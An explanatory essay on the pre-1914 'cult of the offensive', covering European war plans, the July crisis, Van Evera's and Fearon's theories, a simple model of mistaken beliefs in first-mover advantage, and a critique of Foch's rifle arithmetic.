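# The cult of the offensive before 1914 and mistaken beliefs in first-mover advantage

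## War plans, mobilization and first-move advantage in 1914

The cult of the offensive is the belief that attackers have the advantage in war and that wars will be short and decisive. The American political scientists Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, and Jack Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argued that this belief was widespread in Europe before 1914, that it was mistaken, and that it helped cause the First World War.

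By 1914 a repeating rifle could fire twenty to thirty bullets a minute and a machine gun about 600, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. A defender could fire these weapons from a trench behind barbed wire, while the attacker had to cross open ground. Railways also helped the defender, who could bring up reserves on his own lines while an invader had to march or repair captured track. Van Evera points to four wars that had already shown what the new defensive weapons could do: the American Civil War, Russia's wars with Turkey in 1877–78 and with Japan in 1904–05, and Britain's war with the Boers in South Africa. Yet between 1892 and 1913 every European power adopted an offensive doctrine, and every continental power entered the war with a plan to attack. Snyder added that if no state could easily overrun another, the European balance of power should have been extremely stable,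 but every state feared invasion.

### Mass armies and alliances

Most of the soldiers in these plans were civilians in peacetime. The continental powers conscripted young men, trained them for a few years and sent them home as reservists. France copied the system from Germany after losing the war of 1870–71, and abolished the remaining exemptions in 1905 (Cosson 2014, *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*). Standing armies were still large. In 1904 Russia had about 1.1 million men under arms, Germany 607,000, France 575,000 and Austria-Hungary 362,000.

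Mobilization turned a peacetime army into a wartime one by calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier. The government posted notices, the men reported to depots for uniforms and rifles, and trains carried the units forward on timetables that staff officers had worked out long before. By Van Evera's account, an army could multiply its strength this way in two weeks. A country that started late might have to face a wartime army with a peacetime one during that time, so generals counted delay in days and sometimes hours. The timetables were also hard to change once mobilization had begun. Russia's leaders did not at first realize that a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary alone, would interfere with a general one later.

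Mobilization was not in itself an act of war, since an army could in principle assemble behind its own border and stay there. Germany's war plan did not allow its army to do this.

Two alliances linked the mobilizations. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance between 1879 and 1882, and France and Russia concluded theirs between 1892 and 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but no treaty obliged it to fight for either. France, Russia and Britain became known as the Entente. Italy stayed out in 1914, which left Germany and Austria-Hungary as the Central Powers.

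### The German and French plans

Germany's planners expected to fight France and Russia at once. They also worried about a long war, because Germany's industry and cities depended on imported raw materials and food. *Pre-war Military Planning* (Seligmann 2019) sets out the traditional account, in which Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891, tried to solve both problems by defeating the enemies quickly, one after the other. Russia had too much room to retreat, so France had to come first, and since forts and mountains covered the short Franco-German border, the attack had to go around them. In a memorandum of December 1905, Schlieffen proposed to march through Belgium and the Netherlands and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization, before turning east. Historians have since disputed whether the memorandum was ever a working war plan.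 His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, dropped the Dutch part of the route. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein 2021) explains that this squeezed the advance into a narrower corridor and meant the army would have to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, at the very start. In 1913 Moltke also canceled the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, which left Germany no way to fight Russia without first attacking France.

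General Joseph Joffre, who took over both the command of the French army and its planning in 1911, drew up Plan XVII. The previous plan, of 1909, had held a central mass of troops ready to counterattack wherever the Germans came. Joffre wanted to attack, but he could not go through Belgium because France hoped for help from Britain, a guarantor of Belgian neutrality. That left the difficult ground of Lorraine. *The Planning of the War* describes four armies advancing into Alsace and Lorraine, the provinces lost in 1871, on either side of the German fortresses at Metz and Thionville. A fifth army stood in reserve, and the commanders had their final orders on May 1, 1914, according to Mental Floss' *French Finalize War Plan with Fatal Flaws*. The plan fixed where the armies would assemble far more firmly than what they would do next. Cosson calls it foremost a concentration plan, and Joffre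 later explained that he had decided only to attack with everything he had. The French also pressed Russia to attack Germany at the same time, so that the Germans would have to fight on two fronts from the start.

### From Sarajevo to general war

The July crisis lasted just over five weeks, and for most of the first four very little happened in public. Open University's *The July Crisis* and LibreTexts' *July Crisis* list the diplomatic steps, and Van Evera gives the times of the main mobilization orders.

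- June 28: Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shoots dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife in Sarajevo.
- July 5–6: An Austrian envoy, Count Hoyos, visits Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promise unconditional support, the "blank check."
- July 7: Ministers in Vienna decide on an ultimatum that they mean Serbia to reject. They later hold it back until the French president and prime minister have left a state visit to Russia.
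- July 23: Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum and gives Serbia 48 hours.
- July 25: Serbia accepts nearly every demand, and mobilizes. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and mobilizes part of its army. At 4 p.m. Russia starts to telegraph orders for preliminary measures; the last goes out at 3:26 the next morning. France begins preliminary measures of its own.
- July 26: Britain proposes a mediation conference. Berlin and Vienna ignore it.
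- July 28: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. The Kaiser suggests that the Austrians halt in Belgrade.
- July 29: Austrian guns bombard Belgrade. Russia orders a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and Germany warns that it will mobilize in reply. Overnight Bethmann Hollweg tries for the first time to restrain Vienna.
- July 30: At 6 p.m. Russia orders full mobilization.
- July 31: Berlin has reliable confirmation at 11:45 a.m. and orders preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. Germany sends ultimatums to Russia and France.
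- August 1: Germany declares war on Russia. Germany and France order general mobilization.
- August 2: German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany demands passage through Belgium, and Belgium refuses.
- August 3: Germany declares war on France. Italy announces that it will stay neutral.
- August 4: German troops are in Belgium. A British deadline runs out at 11 p.m., and by the end of the day, as the historian Gordon Martel notes, five of Europe's six great powers are at war.

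### The terms of the argument

A handful of terms recur in the argument over these weeks, and some are easy to confuse.

The *offense-defense balance* is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it, given the weapons, transport and armies of the time. Even railway gauge can shift it. Russia laid its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors did, which made supply harder for any invader and also for a Russian army going the other way. Jervis (1978), who gives this example in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, split the balance into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defensive forces to offset a dollar of attacking ones, which matters most for arms races. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack first or wait to be attacked, which matters most in a crisis. Jervis added that where soldiers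 can dig in quickly, a strong defense also protects territory an attacker seizes at the outset, which is why Britain and France found it so hard to push the Germans out of France after 1914.

*First-move advantage* is what a side gains by striking or mobilizing before its opponent. The true advantage can differ from the perceived one. During the crisis, Joffre warned the French cabinet that, once Germany had begun to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. His warning is evidence of what he believed, or wanted the ministers to believe, but the real loss from a day's delay may have been different.

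A *preemptive war* begins because one side thinks that a clash is imminent and that moving first would give it an advantage. Van Evera also counts a war as preemptive if a state mobilizes early to get ahead of its rival and the mobilization sets off the fighting. The German plan for Liège is a small example of preemptive reasoning. Moltke wrote before the war that the attack could succeed only if it came at once, before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts.

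In a *preventive war*, one side chooses to fight now because it expects to be weaker later, whether or not anyone expects an imminent attack. Bethmann Hollweg conceded during the war that it had been preventive "in a certain sense," and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being beaten but would be unable to in two years.

A *window* is a period in which a state is temporarily stronger than its rival (a window of opportunity) or weaker (a window of vulnerability). Under its program of 1913–14, Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years. German officers therefore believed they had a window of opportunity that would close by about 1917 and be followed by a window of vulnerability.

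Preemption concerns timing over hours or days and prevention concerns timing over years, but one person can have both motives. A general who would rather fight in 1914 than in 1917 also has good reason to want his army mobilized first.

### Where the thesis came from

The theory is older than the 1984 articles. It appears in Jervis's earlier work on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy endangered every other country with a coast, trade or colonies. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance. States can arm themselves without frightening their neighbors much when defense is easier, but when attack is easier, even a state satisfied with what it has may have to behave like an aggressor.

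Jervis used 1914 as an example. Prussia's quick, easy victories under Bismarck between 1864 and 1871 had surprised observers, who assumed that the next war would look the same. Governments therefore sought allies in advance, armed quickly, and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. Jervis wrote that if they had known what trenches and machine guns would do, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading enemy territory. He added that war might have broken out anyway. He also pointed to the sea, where everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts made an early attack hopeless, and both fleets prepared to defend themselves. The comparison is suggestive because the governments and the crisis were the same and only the expected advantage of attacking first differed. But it is limited evidence about armies, because navies do not take territory.

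In Summer 1984, seventy years after the assassination in Sarajevo, *International Security* published a group of essays on the subject titled "The Great War and the Nuclear Age," including consecutive articles by Van Evera and Snyder. Van Evera developed the illustration into a full causal argument that belief in the offensive contributed to almost everything that went wrong in July 1914, from German expansionism to the haste of the mobilizations.

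As the group's title indicates, its second subject was nuclear strategy. American strategists were then arguing over counterforce, meaning weapons and defenses directed at the enemy's own nuclear forces. Under the older doctrine, assured destruction, each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither had a reason to shoot first. Accurate missiles that could destroy the other side's missiles before launch threatened to restore that reason. Van Evera also counted President Reagan's missile defense program as counterforce, since a shield that stops the enemy's retaliation makes a first strike safer. He warned that a world of counterforce would reproduce the conditions of 1914: secrecy, large windows, and crises in which a small mistake could not be undone. Newsday's *The war that failed to end all wars* also compared the short-war illusion of 1914, the supposed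 general expectation that the fighting would end in weeks or months, with the Reagan administration's talk of winnable nuclear wars.

None of this makes the history wrong, but the thesis came with a policy lesson, so readers have some reason to check whether the evidence from 1914 was clear-cut enough to support it, as others soon did. According to the contents listed by Harvard's Belfer Center, one anthology includes work by Jervis, the two 1984 articles, and work by their best-known critics, Scott Sagan in 1986 and Keir Lieber in 2000.

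The thesis requires that the people who made the decisions held the belief, that the belief was false given what each government needed its army to do, and that it caused the war. The last condition fails if leaders who fully understood what machine guns could do would have fought in 1914 anyway.

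## How believing in the offensive could cause war

A government that thinks attack is easy expects both its own attacks and its neighbors' to succeed, so it sees more to gain from war and more to fear from waiting. Van Evera drew on earlier writing about the security dilemma to list five dangers that grow when the offense is strong: expansion, preemption, wider windows of opportunity and vulnerability, diplomacy by fait accompli, and secrecy. He argued that all five had grown by 1914 because Europeans thought the offense was strong, although it was weak.

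### The five dangers

Believing that conquest is easy can cause war by encouraging states to expand at each other's expense. Even a fairly contented state may be tempted, and a state that fears it cannot hold its frontier wants a better one farther out, along with the mines, farmland and harbors it would need in a war. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, added that when conquest is easy, a state can use one captured province to take the next. A small loss may then lead to a total one, so neighbors resist each other's gains more fiercely. Each state also knows that its neighbors face the same temptation and fear, so it has some reason to expect aggression even from a neighbor that has shown none.

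Belief in the offensive also tightens alliances. A state that thinks it cannot defend itself alone depends on its allies, so it has to protect them from defeat, even in a quarrel they started. Local conflicts then spread more easily. This part of the theory is important for explaining the First World War, which began as a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

If a slight superiority in numbers is enough to take territory, each side has an incentive to preempt, either by gaining that superiority first or by stopping the other side from gaining it. Both attacking and mobilizing can forestall an enemy's attack or mobilization, so the Russian mobilization orders of July 1914 could be preemptive even if nobody in St. Petersburg saw any value in firing the first shot.

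Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, describes several ways mobilization can lead to war. A rival that mobilizes more slowly may attack at once, before it falls behind. A state that finishes mobilizing first may attack while its lead lasts. If both finish and neither has attacked, the poorer state may do so because it can't afford to keep its reservists under arms.

The same arithmetic applies to windows, where the balance of power shifts over years. A rival's plan to raise a few more army corps changes little if attackers need a large superiority, but those corps may decide whether a state survives if attackers need only a small one. Belief in the offensive also makes war look like a more practical remedy, since the rising rival should be easy to overrun now. A declining state rushes negotiations and has little faith in the results, because the rising state may break any agreement once it has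 grown.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might save it from attack today, but nothing will hold it to its word later. Powell (2006) traced both preventive and preemptive war to a large and rapid shift in power. The feared shift comes from the rival's growth in a preventive war and from the first strike in a preemptive one.

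A fait accompli is a move that a state makes without warning, so that others must either accept the result or fight over it. The state can't then back down without humiliation, and it uses this to press the others to give way. If they refuse, neither side has an easy way out of the dispute. The tactic is more attractive when conquest seems easy, because losing a dispute may then be more dangerous than risking a war. But it is also more likely to go wrong then, because the gain would do more to change the balance of power and others will react faster to stop it. Since only a few people can know about the move beforehand, few can point out mistakes in it. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, which its ministers meant Serbia to reject, is the most likely example from the July crisis.

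Van Evera came to think that secrecy was the most important danger when moving first brings an advantage. A state that hopes to gain from surprise cannot say plainly what it would fight for, because a clear ultimatum also tells the other side when to expect an attack. The advisers of Frederick the Great of Prussia thought Austria might give up the territory he wanted, but he attacked in 1740 without first asking for it, because asking would have put the Austrians on their guard. States also hide their strength. Before the 1973 war, Egypt planted stories in the Western press that its forces were unready and that its anti-aircraft missiles barely worked. The deception left Israel open to surprise, as Egypt intended, but it also gave Israel less reason to make concessions before the war.

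Secrecy also keeps critics at home from challenging a plan. Japan's navy told so few people about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor that even the government's main decision-making body did not know of it. After the war, some of the officials who had not been told said they would have opposed it.

By 1998 Van Evera had extended the list to ten. Some of the new entries split up old ones, and others concern failed negotiations and arms races. The most interesting addition is that a mistaken belief in the offensive can become partly true. An army that believes in attack buys weapons and writes plans for attack, and these can make conquest easier than it would otherwise have been. They also give the neighbors a better reason to be afraid.

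The list is so broad that a theorist can easily find behavior that fits it, which is something of a problem. Almost any serious crisis will contain some secrecy, some haste and a harsh ultimatum. Military governments may be secretive by habit, and incompetent ministers blunder whatever the military balance. Van Evera concedes as much about 1914. To support the theory, the evidence has to show that people acted in these ways because of their beliefs about attack and defense.

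### What makes it pay to move first

Van Evera's 1984 article breaks the incentive to preempt into three factors: how secretly a side can mobilize or attack, how far the secret move would shift the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory the new ratio would let that side conquer or defend. All three are necessary. If the other side sees the move at once and responds, the first mover gains no lead. If the move is secret but doesn't change the ratio, the first mover has no advantage to exploit. A better ratio helps little if the defenders can hold their ground anyway.

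A government can't call up a million men for long without foreigners noticing, but it may only need to keep the secret long enough to gain a useful head start on its rival. Preparing quickly increases that head start, though good intelligence lets the rival respond sooner.

Suppose that two equal armies each quadruple in size over fourteen days, adding the same number of men each day, and that one starts mobilizing two days before the other. The first army is ahead by about 1.4 to 1 when the second starts, 1.2 to 1 a week into its own mobilization, and 1.1 to 1 after two weeks. Real mobilizations were not so smooth, and a general can get better odds at one point by massing his troops there. Still, this lead is useless if an attacker needs three men for every defender. It is worth having only if odds of 1.2 or 1.4 to 1 are enough to win ground.

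The offense-defense balance affects how much a first move matters. Van Evera gives the example of a surprise that reverses the ratio of forces between two states, so that the side with half its rival's strength ends up with twice as much. If an attacker needs a superiority of 3 to 1, neither side can conquer the other before or after the surprise. If 1.5 to 1 is enough, the surprise turns a state in danger of conquest into one that can conquer its rival. A belief that attack is easy therefore makes each day of delay seem more dangerous, even to someone who is exactly right about the railway timetables.

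In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argued that moving first also carries a political penalty. A state that strikes first usually looks like the aggressor, so neutrals may join its enemies and the people it has attacked will fight harder. He thought this penalty usually outweighed the military gain, which is one reason he considered real first-move advantages rare. A general staff that considers only military factors will overestimate the advantage of striking first, even if its military estimates are sound.

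### Belief without the reality

These dangers can arise even when the offense is weak, because a minister deciding whether to mobilize acts on the harm he expects from delay and learns the actual harm only afterwards. Van Evera argued in 1998 that perceiving an offensive advantage raises the same dangers "even without the reality," and that perceptions had larger effects than the actual balance between offense and defense. In his book, he found a substantial real advantage to moving first in perhaps four of the wars he examined, but thought the illusion of one was common.

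Belief in the offensive is dangerous whether it is true or false. If it is false, a state that acts on it gets less from its attack than it expected. Somebody could also, at least in principle, have corrected the mistake by showing the state's leaders that they were wrong. If attack really had been easy in 1914, better information would have confirmed everyone's fears.

The theory is harder to refute when it concerns leaders' beliefs about the offensive rather than the military facts, because after any war one can say that the attacker must have thought attacking was to its advantage. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders thought before they decided, and ideally a comparison with leaders who thought otherwise. The logic needs checking before the evidence for 1914, because it isn't obvious that a mistaken belief held by one or two governments is enough to start a war that neither wants.

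In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) complained that Jervis and Van Evera show how a strong offense might make war more attractive but, with few exceptions, do not explain why the two sides fail to find a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. War destroys things, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than a war would. Fearon also thought they paid too little attention to the possibility that leaders would see the danger and take steps against it, for example by forming alliances more actively.

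### A model of a false belief

A small model helps isolate the effect of a false belief. Two states divide something worth 1, and at peace each holds 0.5. Each chooses whether to strike or wait without knowing the other's choice. "Strike" can stand for a mobilization that leads to war. War leaves each side 0.15 worse off. If both strike at once, neither gains an edge, and each ends with 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35. If only one strikes, it gains a first-move advantage, *a*, at the other's expense, so the striker ends with 0.35 + *a* and its victim with 0.35 − *a*.

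Now take a state that thinks its rival will strike with probability *q*. If it strikes, it gets 0.35 for certain, plus *a* in the cases where the rival waits:

0.35 + (1 − *q*)*a*

If it waits, it keeps 0.5 when the rival also waits and ends with 0.35 − *a* when the rival strikes:

0.5(1 − *q*) + *q*(0.35 − *a*)

Striking is better when the first expression is larger than the second. The terms in *qa* cancel, which leaves 0.15*q* > 0.15 − *a*, or

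*q* > 1 − *a*/0.15.

The right-hand side is the level of suspicion at which a state strikes first. It falls as the state's estimate of the first-mover advantage rises. The last column of the table gives the divisions that neither side would strike first to change, if both believed in the same *a*.

| Believed advantage *a* | Expected result of striking a rival that waits | Expected result of waiting and being struck | Suspicion needed before striking looks better | One side's share in a stable division |
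|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | above 67% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.23 | above 20% | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | none | none exists |

Suppose the true advantage of striking first is 0.05. In a crisis, a state that knows this will attack only if it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is at least two in three. A state that believes the advantage is 0.12 will attack once it puts that chance slightly above one in five. It can do this while thinking an attack unlikely and preferring peace (0.50) to a successful surprise attack (0.47). A state that believes the advantage is 0.20 will prefer to strike whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, it expects 0.55 from striking and 0.50 from peace. If the rival attacks, it expects 0.35 from striking too and 0.15 from waiting.

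The deluded state's actual payoff depends on the true advantage. If it strikes alone, it ends with 0.40, when it could have kept 0.50 by doing nothing. Its victim ends with 0.30, and the striker's generals may take doing better than the victim as proof that they were right.

One state's mistake can be enough to make both states strike, even if the other state judges the advantage correctly. Suppose the other state knows that the advantage is only 0.05 and that its rival is convinced it is 0.20. It can expect the rival to strike. It will end with 0.30 if it waits and 0.35 if it strikes too, so it strikes, and both states finish with 0.35.

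To a historian, the well-informed state's order to mobilize looks just like the deluded state's order, and both governments will say that they could not wait. An early mobilization is therefore weak evidence that the government behind it shared the cult of the offensive, since it may only have known that its neighbor did. This reasoning depends on there being some true advantage to striking first, however small. If *a* were really zero, the informed state would get 0.35 whether it struck or waited, and would have no reason to hurry.

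In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of nuclear attack could multiply as each side came to fear the other's fear. The model allows something similar if neither state is sure what the other believes. Suppose both know that any given government has a 25 percent chance of believing in 0.20, a 45 percent chance of believing in 0.12 and a 30 percent chance of knowing the truth. Governments that believe in 0.20 strike in any case. That alone puts suspicion at 25 percent, above the 20 percent limit for those that believe in 0.12, so they strike too. Suspicion is then 70 percent, which is above even the well-informed governments' limit of 67 percent, so they also strike. If only 15 percent of governments had believed in 0.20, and the rest had known this, both the middle group and the well-informed could have kept waiting.

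History offers little support for this model, alarming as its arithmetic is. Van Evera looked for wars in which a state attacked because it thought its rival feared an attack from it, and found only one weak example, in Israeli discussions before the 1967 war. Following Jervis, he suggests that states rarely grasp how threatening they look to others. They often expect to be attacked, but attribute this to the rival's greed or ambition. The model is more realistic in its simpler part, where a state moves early because it thinks its rival is about to attack for reasons of its own.

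### Fearon's bargaining condition

So far, the model fixes each state's share of the prize at half. Perhaps the two states could avoid war by dividing the prize differently. Fearon's 1995 article shows when this is possible.

Let *f* be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if it is attacked first. The costs of war are *c*A for state A and *c*B for state B, in the same units as the prize. A will leave the peace alone only if its share is at least *f* − *c*A, which is what it expects from striking. B will do so only if A's share is no more than *s* + *c*B, since otherwise B would do better to strike. Some share satisfies both conditions as long as *f* − *c*A is no greater than *s* + *c*B. Rearranged, this means that no peaceful division can hold once

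*f* − *s* > *c*A + *c*B.

Peace becomes impossible when the gap between striking first and being struck first exceeds the joint costs of the war. In the model above, *f* is 0.5 + *a* and *s* is 0.5 − *a*, so the gap is 2*a*. The joint costs are 0.30, so this happens when *a* passes 0.15, the same point at which the suspicion needed to justify a strike falls to zero. If both sides believe *a* is 0.20, each would want at least 0.55 to keep the peace, but there is only 1 to share between them.

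Fearon compares states that see an advantage in striking first to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust an agreement to leave each other alone, because each knows the other would shoot if he had a clear shot. Repeated dealings don't build trust as they might in business, because a man who wrongly trusts the other the first time is killed.

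The condition also helps explain what happens when only one side is mistaken about the offensive. State A believes the first-mover advantage is 0.20 and wants at least 0.55. State B knows the advantage is 0.05, expects only 0.40 from striking first, and would accept any larger share. A division of 0.57 to 0.43 would suit them both, but A will still attack if it thinks B shares its view of the offensive. A will then assume that B expects 0.55 from striking first and won't be content with 0.43, so it will regard B's concession as a trick. The concession would work only if A learned that B thinks much less of the offensive than A does, and B convinced A that the offer was sincere.

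Fearon did not think that this extreme case described 1914. He wrote that European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but that nobody in the July crisis argued that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats settled. That argument would have been odd, since the powers had all been living at peace with the same weapons. Leaders also became concerned about moving first only late in the crisis, and to the end they weighed this against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon made the milder claim that a large perceived advantage narrows the range of bargains that can hold, as the last column of the table shows between 0.05 and 0.12, and so makes every other obstacle to agreement more serious. With so little room, a few threatening steps taken to show resolve may be enough to commit both sides to war.

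### Objections to the model

The effect of an offensive advantage depends on what the term means. The condition above concerns a state's chance of winning if it attacks rather than waits. Fearon points out that new weapons or tactics might instead make battles more decisive, making total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Leaders who care most about survival should then be more careful. For example, a king might fear ruin so much that he values an even chance of gaining or losing everything no more than a secure quarter of the total. After costs, such a war is worth 0.10 to him instead of 0.35, so he will accept a much worse settlement to avoid it. Fearon's 1997 paper uses this argument to explain why war in Europe seemed to be less frequent in periods when the offense was stronger.

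Van Evera accepted the deduction but replied that very few policymakers in history have given a strong offense as a reason for caution. This reply has some force for the cult of the offensive, because its believers tended to think that the decisive victory would be their own. But the deduction does show that believing attack is easy isn't dangerous by itself. It is dangerous only when leaders are also confident that their own side will do the attacking, or afraid that the other side will attack if they don't.

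The cost of war in the model is also a belief. The figure of 0.15 is only an illustration, and the results depend on how *a* compares with it. If leaders believed in an advantage of 0.12 but thought that war would cost each side 0.30, they would wait until suspicion passed 60 percent before striking. At an expected cost of 0.10, they would strike without any suspicion at all. Both halves of the cult of the offensive therefore encourage leaders to strike first. Faith in the attack raises the expected reward, and the short-war illusion lowers the expected cost, because leaders who expect a short war expect it to be less costly.

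A more serious limitation is that the two states in the model can't communicate or negotiate. They get no warning of each other's moves, and nothing happens that might correct a false belief. In the July crisis, by contrast, governments exchanged telegrams for weeks. When the believed advantage is below 0.15, each state prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Fearon finds it farfetched that two governments would fail to solve such a problem if coordination were the only obstacle, since they could tell each other that they meant to wait.

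Talk may not be so effective here, though. A state that means to strike does better by exactly *a* if its rival waits, so it has every reason to promise peace, just as an honest state would. The rival therefore cannot tell from words alone which kind of state it faces, and the reassurance has to be very good to keep a believer in 0.12 below 20 percent suspicion. A visible and risky step, such as keeping the reservists at home, would be more convincing. Unfortunately, this is also the step that seems most reckless to someone who believes in the offensive.

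The model also reduces everything to a single choice. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) starts from a one-shot game with fixed armaments, then lets the states meet repeatedly and choose their own arms, and finally breaks war into a series of operations whose costs depend on how the fighting goes. Moving from an extreme advantage for the defense to an extreme advantage for the offense still shifts the states out of a peaceful equilibrium. This is some evidence that the basic result does not depend on playing only once, but it is weaker evidence about the middle of the range, where 1914 probably belongs.

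### Why peace does not correct the belief

The model suggests one reason the cult of the offensive lasted for decades among military professionals, even if it was wrong. In a quiet year, when each state puts the chance of attack at perhaps 5 percent, a government that believes the first-mover advantage is 0.05 and one that believes it is 0.12 both wait, so another year of peace fits both beliefs equally well. When a crisis raises the suspected chance of attack to 30 percent, only the government that believes in the larger advantage strikes.

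This also partly answers Fearon's point that Europe's leaders had long lived at peace with the same weapons. In the model, that peace is evidence against a shared belief in an advantage above 0.15, but not against a belief in a slightly smaller one, which is harmless until something alarms the people who hold it.

States have few other chances to learn how large the first-mover advantage is. A state can test it directly only by launching a surprise attack, and by the time it finds out that it gained 0.05 instead of 0.12, it can't take the attack back. Even a war may not reveal the true advantage, because if both sides strike at once, neither goes first and each gets 0.35 whatever the advantage was. Wars between other countries provide evidence, and there had been several before 1914, but an officer can usually find a reason why a foreign army's experience doesn't apply to his own.

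Secrecy then makes the error harder to correct. In 1740 Frederick the Great wrongly hoped that other states would help him carve up Austria. Foreign governments could not correct him because he hid the planned attack and his reasoning from them. Secret war plans have the same problem, because the foreign governments, rival services and diplomats best placed to find a mistake are the people the planners most want to keep in the dark.

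Disclosure could help in three ways. If experts on both sides compared their evidence and a government lowered its estimate of the first-mover advantage from 0.12 to the true 0.05, the suspicion it needed before striking would rise from 20 to 67 percent. If observers could watch the other side's depots and railway stations, a secret start would gain less time. The true advantage might then fall to 0.02, and a government that knew this would wait until suspicion passed 87 percent. Observers who saw nothing happening would also lower suspicion itself. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, describes safeguards against surprise attack as a form of military cooperation between potential enemies that can leave each of them better defended. But disclosure would hurt any state that counts on surprise, and it would not help if an honest comparison showed that striking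 first really was an advantage.

Secure defenses can lower the true *a*. If fortifications and standing troops meant that a country lost nothing by being attacked first, the true *a* would be zero, and no correctly informed state would gain by striking, even if it was certain of an attack. The defenses also help against a deluded rival. That rival may still attack, but the informed state gets 0.35 whether it strikes or waits, so it can wait to see whether the attack comes. In the nuclear case, Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, particularly stressed the importance of a force that could survive the first blow, partly because such a force leaves less reason to react to a false alarm.

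A defense deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it will work. Machine guns, barbed wire and trenches made a very strong defense, and every general staff in Europe knew about them. But the decision to attack depended on whether planners thought these defenses would stop their armies.

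## What armies wrote and why they planned to attack

The phrase "cult of the offensive" goes back to Joffre, one of the generals it describes. In his memoirs he wrote of a "culte de l'offensive" and admitted that it had been a little unreasoned. Van Evera quotes him along with more than a dozen other officers and politicians, most of whom spoke or wrote in the years just before the war.

In Germany, Schlieffen called attack the best defense, and the younger Moltke agreed. Joffre declared in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive." The British general R.C.B. Haking promised that the offensive "will win as sure as there is a sun in the heavens," and his colleague W.G. Knox wrote that the defensive was never an acceptable role to a Briton. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, said in 1909 that Russia's enemies were preparing their armies to strike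 rapid and decisive blows and that Russia had to do the same. Even some Belgian officers wanted to attack, partly to avoid being ignored.

French politicians held similar views. President Fallières thought only the offensive suited the temperament of French soldiers. Émile Driant, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, predicted in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war and that wars would be short.

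These people were making different claims. Driant's forecast is an example of the short-war illusion. Haking was predicting who would win. Fallières and Knox were describing national character, and someone could agree with them and still expect the attack to fail. Sukhomlinov was describing what the neighbors were doing, and an officer who thought the defense stronger might have drawn the same conclusion if he hated to leave the initiative to the enemy. Praise of the attack was common before 1914, but only some of it was an estimate of the offense-defense balance.

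### Foch's arithmetic

Ferdinand Foch taught at the French staff college in the late 1890s and published his lectures in 1903 as *The Principles of War*. He claimed that any improvement in firearms was bound to strengthen the attack in the end, and he tried to prove it mathematically.

Foch argued that faster-firing rifles increased the attacker's advantage. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute than the defenders. If both sides have rifles that fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Van Evera presents this as an argument about the machine gun, but Foch was writing about rifles.

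Foch's sum is correct but proves very little, because the attackers fire twice as many bullets as the defenders with either rifle. If the 2,000 men were defending, the same figures would show that faster rifles favor the defense. Foch had shown only that more rifles beat fewer. He credited this advantage to the attack because he assumed that a competent attacker would gather superior numbers at the point he chose.

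He also counted bullets fired when he should have counted men hit. A defender lies behind cover with his rifle resting on something and has often measured the range in advance. An attacker has to get up and run. Suppose, for illustration, that one defender's bullet in 100 hits somebody and one attacker's bullet in 500 does.

| Shots per man per minute | Attackers hit each minute | Defenders hit each minute | Balance in favor of the defense |
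|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The faster rifle now multiplies the defenders' advantage by ten, just as it multiplied the attackers' advantage in Foch's version. Counted this way, the defense has the advantage whenever its bullets are more than twice as likely to hit as the attackers' bullets. The attackers can bear more losses because there are more of them, but here they also lose a larger share of their force in the first minute of rapid fire, 5 percent compared with the defenders' 4 percent.

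Attackers are at a further disadvantage because they have to cross the ground to the trench, and better rifles did not help them cross it faster. Suppose the crossing takes five minutes and they cannot shoot while they run. At one shot a minute, the defenders fire 5,000 bullets and hit 50 men. At ten shots a minute, they hit 500. At twenty, which was possible with a good rifle in 1914, they hit 1,000, and only half of the attacking force arrives.

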